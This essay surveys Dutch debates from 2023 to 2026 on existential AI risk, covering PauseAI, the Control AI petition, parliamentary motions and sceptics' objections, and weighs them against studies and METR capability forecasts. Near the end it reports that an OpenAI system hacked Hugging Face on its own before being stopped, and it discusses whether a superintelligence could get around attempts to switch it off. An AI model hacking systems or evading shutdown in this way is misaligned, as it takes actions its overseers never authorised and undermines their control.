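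By 2026 PauseAI had chapters in about a dozen countries. Meindertsma chaired its board, Barten was also a board member, and the Future of Life Institute was its largest single funder. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI faced scrutiny that April because the man accused of trying to firebomb Altman's home had posted on its chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

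### The Control AI petition

Meindertsma worked on the petition with Kees Verhoeven, a former D66 MP and the founder of Bureau Digitale Zaken, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the VVD. In June 2023 they launched "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI") and defended it in an op-ed in de Volkskrant.

In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), state secretary Van Huffelen dated the petition 12 June. Dommering (2023), an emeritus professor of information law, wrote that the Tweede Kamer received it on 13 June, the day of the op-ed. Both dates are correct if the initiators put the petition online a day before they presented it.

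The number of signatories is less certain. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, reported that dozens of former politicians, academics and writers had signed, while Dommering counted nearly 600 "well-known" Dutch people from the start. Dommering's figure is more precise and more likely to be the total. The columnists Bas Heijne and Sander Schimmelpenninck were among the signatories.

The initiators wanted European AI rules before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. They wanted every ministry to map the areas where AI would have a "fundamental influence", so that politicians could see where they needed to regulate. The petition also asked for more research into the risks of AI, and for a rule that people must be able to tell when AI has produced something or when they are communicating with it. Verhoeven and Thiessen argued that policymakers would have done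 much more against market power, privacy violations and disinformation if they had known in the early years of the internet what they knew in 2023. "We must not be passive again," they wrote. Neither Security Management's summary nor Van Huffelen's reply mentions a pause.

The text mentioned existential risk, but less than Meindertsma had wanted. He told van Heezik that his first version gave it more space, but that fewer people would have signed it. The initiators therefore shifted the emphasis to existing risks such as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Meindertsma saw no conflict in this, because he thought people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers.

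Waag Future Lab and Bits of Freedom, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and civil rights, still refused to sign. Van Heezik attributed this to an allergy to x-risk among such organisations, which make the distraction argument that talk of extinction helps the technology industry escape regulation today. Both organisations wanted the regulation of present harm that the petition asked for, but its mention of extinction kept them from signing. The compromise brought in columnists and former politicians, but did not win over the groups with the most experience of lobbying on digital rights. It also allowed the government to answer the petition without discussing extinction.

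### A motion in seventeen seconds

Parliament had already voted on AI safety research by then. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 introduced a motion on the subject on 28 March 2023, during a short debate about the government's use of algorithms (Tweede Kamer, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2023). *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) asked the government to see how it could encourage new scientific research on AI safety, for example through NWO, the Dutch Research Council. The Kamer adopted the motion unanimously on 4 April (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2023).

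The motion's wording covers much more than extinction risk, so the vote was not clearly a success for the people who feared extinction. Dekker-Abdulaziz defined AI alignment as bringing applications into line with "our norms and values", and described AI safety research as research in that area. Under this definition, a fraud-detection algorithm that discriminates against single mothers on welfare is a failure of alignment, and the other speakers that day talked mostly about such algorithms. An MP could therefore vote for the motion without ever having heard of superintelligence.

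On the same day, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD introduced another motion, which led the government to start work on a position paper about generative AI. Only the small Van Haga group voted against the motion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

### What Van Huffelen answered

On 30 March, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party put five written questions to Van Huffelen about the pause letter. Van Huffelen replied on 27 June, when the six-month pause would have been about half over. The questions and answers are in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023).

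She wrote that she recognised the concerns and that it was good the signatories had raised them. But she said the concerns were largely about future developments, while generative AI was already affecting education and spreading disinformation. "These effects will not be solved by a pause," she wrote, so it was important to act now. She listed what the government was doing, including its work on the AI Act and on supervision of algorithms.

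Van Huffelen's statement about the pause is true but does not answer the letter. Halting the training of stronger systems would leave ChatGPT running, so it could not undo ChatGPT's effects. Leijten may have contributed to the confusion, because she had asked about a pause in the *use* of advanced AI, which might have limited some of those effects. Van Huffelen could have argued that the future dangers were improbable or that a pause would be unenforceable, but she did neither. She knew about the concern, because she had been a guest on *Op1* in March when the programme discussed the existential risk from AI.

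She answered the petition on 7 July, near the end of a long letter to the Tweede Kamer that dealt mostly with the government's own algorithms. The initiators had called on politicians to take control, and she replied, "We are doing that." She pointed to the negotiations on the AI Act, in which the government wanted special attention for models such as GPT, and to an AI treaty that the Council of Europe was drafting. In response to the demand that people should know when they are dealing with AI, she promised only to look into how official decisions could always state whether they were based on an algorithm or risk profile.

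She answered the demand for more research into risks by saying that the country was already investing heavily in "AI safety". Her example was a programme of the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, led by the University of Amsterdam with 51 partners from business, government and research. It had a total budget of €87 million and focused on "reliable and explainable" AI. She also mentioned the ELSA labs, where researchers, companies and public bodies study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI.

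Van Huffelen did not name the €87 million programme. It is probably ROBUST, which she had mentioned on 27 June among the government's investments in responsible and safe AI. She had linked to a January 2023 press release about an extra €25 million from the Dutch Research Council. If so, the programme was under way before the motion, the pause letter and the petition, so it cannot have been a response to any of them. The €87 million is also the budget of the whole partnership, so it doesn't show how much the state was spending.

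The programme overlaps only partly with what the campaigners meant by AI safety research. Explainable AI could help with one of their central problems, that developers cannot see what a model is aiming at. Work on reliability could help prevent a model from behaving differently outside its training data. But a hospital or a bank needs both for ordinary systems, and nothing in Van Huffelen's description concerns AI that is more capable than the people supervising it or that resists being switched off. Meindertsma and Barten would therefore have had little reason to count the €87 million as money for their problem. Van Huffelen was still entitled to call it AI safety research under the definition in Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion.

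### Dassen's complaint

The sharpest parliamentary criticism of this record came three years later from Laurens Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt. His policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, called the public debate on AI "inadequate" and said parliament showed an alarming lack of urgency. The paper has no exact date, but it includes a motion count dated 15 May 2026 and calls for a European AI summit that summer, so Dassen was judging the debate of 2026 as well as that of 2023.

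By his count, MPs first tabled motions on AI in 2022, when they made up three of 5,010, and tabled about 25 a year after that. Forty of the motions were mainly about the opportunities of AI. Another 29 expressed some concern, and only eight of those asked for regulation. Over the same period, MPs tabled 916 motions on asylum. The count probably understates parliament's interest, because much of the Dutch discussion was about "algorithms". In the debate of 28 March 2023, MPs tabled one motion on AI safety and ten on algorithms or access to government data.

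Dassen also said that in the general political debate of 2023 he had asked for each ministry to analyse the effects of AI, an idea much like one in the June petition. Prime Minister Mark Rutte called this "too bureaucratic". The Kamer adopted the motion anyway, and Van Huffelen responded with a letter, which Dassen considered generic, promising that the government would watch developments closely.

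## What did the sceptics object, and how good are the replies?

Dassen complained that MPs paid too little attention to AI, but Roel Dobbe, an assistant professor at TU Delft, feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract politicians from harm that AI was already doing. Other sceptics objected that the extinction story served the technology industry's interests, or that it was far-fetched.

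### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harm?

Dobbe studies how organisations build AI into critical processes. He made the distraction argument in an interview with Computable on 7 June 2023, shortly after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Dobbe called Hinton a hypocrite for keeping quiet when his colleague Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after warning about large AI models, and for later telling CNN that such concerns were less existential than his own.

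Dobbe thought people were ignoring the energy AI consumes, its use to influence elections, and the psychological damage to the badly paid workers, often in former colonies, who label its training data. He also brought up the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In November he told van Heezik that superintelligence was "a handy frame" for technology companies, which could use it to shift attention to future problems and so avoid regulation.

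Meindertsma replied that people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers. Some evidence supports this. He told van Heezik that he preferred to speak of "catastrophic risks", a broader category, and that hackers with AI worried him most. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), co-written by an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, is about how the AI systems of that time could add to existential risk. But Dobbe was talking about the campaigners' effect on everyone else, and campaigners who care about both problems could still draw the public's attention away from one of them.

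Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they divided 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, into groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that stylistic differences would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact.

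The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would be a small distraction effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

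This is much better evidence than the Observatory's own survey, which had no control group. It counts against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or fake news. But reading five headlines is different from following months of news coverage. Respondents could also rate every danger highly, while editors and ministers have to choose which dangers to put on the front page or address in a bill.

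Hoes and Gilardi did not study lawmakers, whose time is much scarcer. Dobbe told Computable that Van Huffelen's officials were so busy with parliament's questions about AI that they had hardly any time to develop policy. He did not say how many of the questions were about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, still lists institutional agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

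Van Heezik's best example of a distracted politician was the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. On 26 October 2023, Sunak quoted the extinction statement, promised an institute to study AI safety and said he would not rush to regulate. Trade unions and human rights organisations complained that they had not been invited to his summit. But the British government had already published its plan for light regulation in March, two months before the extinction statement. Fear of extinction therefore cannot have been why Sunak adopted that policy, though it may have given him a respectable reason to continue it.

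There is less sign in The Hague that talk of extinction distracted from present harm. In the debate of March 2023 MPs concentrated on the government's own algorithms, and Van Huffelen answered the pause letter by pointing to present harm, which took attention away from extinction. Dobbe himself praised her and thought the Netherlands was setting a good example.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had refused to sign the June petition, repeated the objection three years later, when the heads of the AI companies were again warning of AI's dangers. In the group's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), policy adviser Nadia Benaissa wrote that AI was already killing people in Gaza and Iran. She also complained that the AI Act would not apply in full until August 2028. The distraction argument predicts this sort of damage, but Benaissa attributed the delay partly to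 lobbying by American technology companies. She thought the law itself suffered from Europe's wish to join the AI race. Both explanations could be true even if politicians had never worried about extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as a series of premises. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, lets companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems, all of which draws attention away from present harm.

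Swoboda and colleagues found these claims "largely unsupported". They thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They pointed out that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had signed several bills against deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They accepted that some distraction was possible, because present problems and extinction risk sometimes call for different measures. Removing discriminatory text from training data, for example, may do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

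The paper is good at finding gaps in the distraction argument, but its evidence on politicians is a few American examples. These show that a government can deal with present harm while people talk about extinction, but they don't rule out that it would have done more without such talk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute. Overall, the distraction argument looks wrong about the public and unproven about lawmakers, and the Dutch record of 2023 points against it.

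Dobbe also thought the campaigners had the wrong remedy. They hoped to make AI safe through alignment, but he doubted that anyone could build safety into a system. He told van Heezik that there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what context. He wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study AI's risks. Otherwise, he feared, governments would resort to "safety washing", making a show of concern while letting companies do as they like.

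This is sound advice for a hospital that buys an AI system. The bomb is an awkward example, though, because governments try to prevent other countries from building nuclear weapons rather than rely on careful use. That is closer to what PauseAI wanted for the most powerful AI models than to Dobbe's standards for responsible use. Swoboda and colleagues make a related point about people who want to focus on human error instead of superintelligence. Someone may have to study the doomsday scenarios first to know which errors could be fatal.

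A pause also appealed to people with other worries, such as Balázs Bodó, although his interview about one-sided training data may not date from 2023. For someone with his concerns, the fear of extinction could help bring about a pause rather than being a distraction.

### Who gains from the story?

Van Heezik focused more on money, reporting that Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had set aside almost half a billion dollars to recruit talent to fight dangerous AI. Students could get fellowships of $80,000 a year. The foundation also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which supplied Washington with AI experts who influenced policy or even drafted legislation. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn had both invested early in Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful AI company, so public concern about safety could also be good for their business.

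He had evidence against the companies, too. While Sam Altman was discussing the risks of AI with politicians, OpenAI successfully lobbied the European Union to keep ChatGPT out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, which has the strictest rules. Some critics also saw the warnings as advertising, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful.

Van Heezik's history of the research institutes is less reliable. He wrote that Elon Musk and others founded "the first institute" in 2005. Judging by the date, he must have meant the Future of Humanity Institute, which he described as a private institute set up and funded by tech billionaires. But Nick Bostrom founded it, as part of the University of Oxford. The university housed it in a school paid for by James Martin, who made his money in computing. Technology money was therefore involved from the start, but Musk contributed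 only about ten years later.

Van Heezik was right that Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, but left out the other founders, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also called Tallinn, who is Estonian, a Finn, and described him as a co-founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which Tallinn only helped to fund. Most of these mistakes make the billionaires look more important than they were. They did provide money, but professors had started asking about human extinction before most of it arrived.

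Van Heezik conceded that the money did not prove a conspiracy of tech billionaires. He wrote that they were competing with one another, including on safety. His example was OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded partly to break Google's dominance in AI.

Meindertsma thought events at OpenAI in November 2023 proved there was no conspiracy. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, and he was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft and a protest letter from the staff. Meindertsma saw a struggle between people who wanted to make money and scientists worried about the risks. He had called it "very good news" when OpenAI appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, because Shear put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent. Dobbe, who had little sympathy for the safety views of OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also suspected that Sutskever and some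 of the board had wanted to commercialise less hastily.

The crisis is weak evidence for this reading. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, and did not mention extinction. If it fired him over safety, some people at OpenAI believed the warnings enough to risk the company over them, which would be unlikely if the warnings were only advertising. But the outcome also supports van Heezik's case, because the commercial side won within a week.

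A better test is what people who warn of extinction ask for. Executives who sign a statement and then lobby for weaker rules deserve suspicion. The pause that Barten and Meindertsma proposed would have stopped OpenAI from building its next product, so it is hard to see how it served Big Tech. Tallinn's funding is a good reason to check the argument about uncontrollable AI carefully, but it doesn't make the argument better or worse.

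### Is extinction by AI too far-fetched to worry about?

Marleen Stikker gave the bluntest Dutch dismissal of 2023, "Nonsense", but she was answering HUMAN's question of whether AI would soon lead a life of its own, not whether it could wipe out humanity. She directed Waag, the other organisation that had refused to sign the June petition. In an essay for the cultural journal Boekman, Stikker (2023) wrote that technology is "not inherently good or bad", and that people therefore have a responsibility to give it direction. That September, in Cursor's *Education sector should demand compensation from AI companies*, she proposed that universities bill the makers of ChatGPT for the disruption.

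Her position makes sense as a warning against fatalism. If people talk about AI as a creature with its own plans, they may forget that companies build it and that governments can regulate those companies. But PauseAI also believed that people could decide what to build, which is why it protested. A machine would only need to be good at pursuing a badly chosen goal to pose the danger PauseAI feared, and it would not have to be alive.

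The philosopher Gerben Bakker attacked doom-mongering at greater length in an undated essay for the weekly EW, probably published in the summer of 2023. He thought that fear of Terminator-style killer robots kept people from noticing how they were becoming dependent on AI. He imagined a device that people wear all day and that instantly answers every question. Some people would welcome it and others would want to free themselves from it, perhaps violently, so AI might split society without any apocalypse.

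Bakker's concern about dependence is reasonable, but his only support for the claim that superintelligence was "still far away" was Mark Zuckerberg's opinion. Zuckerberg ran Meta, which was also selling AI, so anyone who distrusts Altman's alarm because of his commercial interests should be equally careful with Zuckerberg's reassurance. Bakker also described superintelligence as a machine that makes choices in a "conscious" way, which makes it sound more remote than a system that is merely much better than people at planning. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the extinction statement called for an immediate halt to AI development.

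Dobbe and other critics said there was no scientific evidence that AI could wipe out humanity. Meindertsma asked how much that mattered "given the seriousness of the risks". He thought that people being able to imagine the scenarios was enough to justify research and precaution.

A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. The argument works only if there is reason to think the chance is closer to 1 percent than to one in a billion. Being able to imagine a scenario is not such a reason, since people can also imagine a fatal experiment in a physics laboratory.

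The campaigners had reasons to worry about losing control of AI, but they had no measurement of the risk. Van Heezik mentioned surveys in which AI makers put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 30 percent, while Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher said 5 percent. These are opinions about something that has never happened. But nobody had calculated that the chance was negligible either, and calling the risk "nonsense" is also an estimate. When informed people disagree this much, it is sensible to pay for research and to monitor the largest models. An indefinite pause would also do harm, for example by delaying useful medicines, so uncertainty alone is not enough to justify it.

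Some sceptics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but think people would have plenty of chances to stop it. Daniel Kapitan's remark in Eindhoven that one can switch AI off is an argument of this kind, as is Bennie Mols's list of conditions. Swoboda and colleagues divide these chances into those before and those after a superintelligence exists. They put little trust in the later ones, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them. This is almost true by the definition of superintelligence, so it will not convince anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. The chances to stop it before it exists are less controversial. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and the pause letter was an attempt to follow that advice.

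### How the forecasts of 2023 have fared

In November 2023, according to van Heezik, Meindertsma thought that an AI with the potential to end humanity might exist within a year. He said only that it might, but the prediction looks poor in hindsight. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, months after Meindertsma's year had ended, the best time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour, and a system that fails half of its one-hour programming tasks is not a plausible threat to humanity.

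Evidence since then has cast further doubt on the sceptics' forecasts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Superintelligence still did not exist, so Bakker was not strictly wrong to call it far away, but a reader of his essay would hardly have expected such rapid progress. Nuijten's 2023 guess that AGI might be less than twenty years off looks much more reasonable than it did then.

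Specialists have also had trouble forecasting AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an American forecaster, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure is close to her January prediction, but the comparison is rough because the tasks had become harder in the meantime.

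The exact numbers are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. He found that the doubling time barely changed, but that the time horizons could be off by a factor of more than two. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

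Models also did worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the article also mentions another METR study from the same month, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That is an early version of the self-improvement loop that Barten and Yampolskiy described, though people are still part of it.

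Faster progress weakens the objection that dangerous AI is too far off to think about. It does not show that such AI would try to resist people, or that people would fail to stop it. A time horizon measures how much work a model can do, so a very capable model would score equally well whether or not it reliably did what its users intended.

Meindertsma's narrower fear in 2023 was that an AI would become better than a good hacker at finding security holes, and that criminals could use it to disable most of the world's devices. Nothing on that scale has happened, but this warning has held up better than his remark about extinction. Bits of Freedom wrote that an OpenAI system hacked the AI platform Hugging Face entirely by itself in the summer of 2026.

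Dutch experts disagreed about what to conclude from it. After Alexander Klöpping talked on television about AI wiping out humanity, the computer scientist Felienne Hermans and ten others responded in a letter to Vrij Nederland, apparently in September 2026. They agreed that a hack carried out with the help of language models was serious, but not that it made extinction likely, and they found no basis for the 10 percent chance that Klöpping seemed to be referring to. They wrote that an AI agent depends on ordinary software and network connections, which people can monitor and close. OpenAI had stopped the experiment, but only after discovering what was going on.
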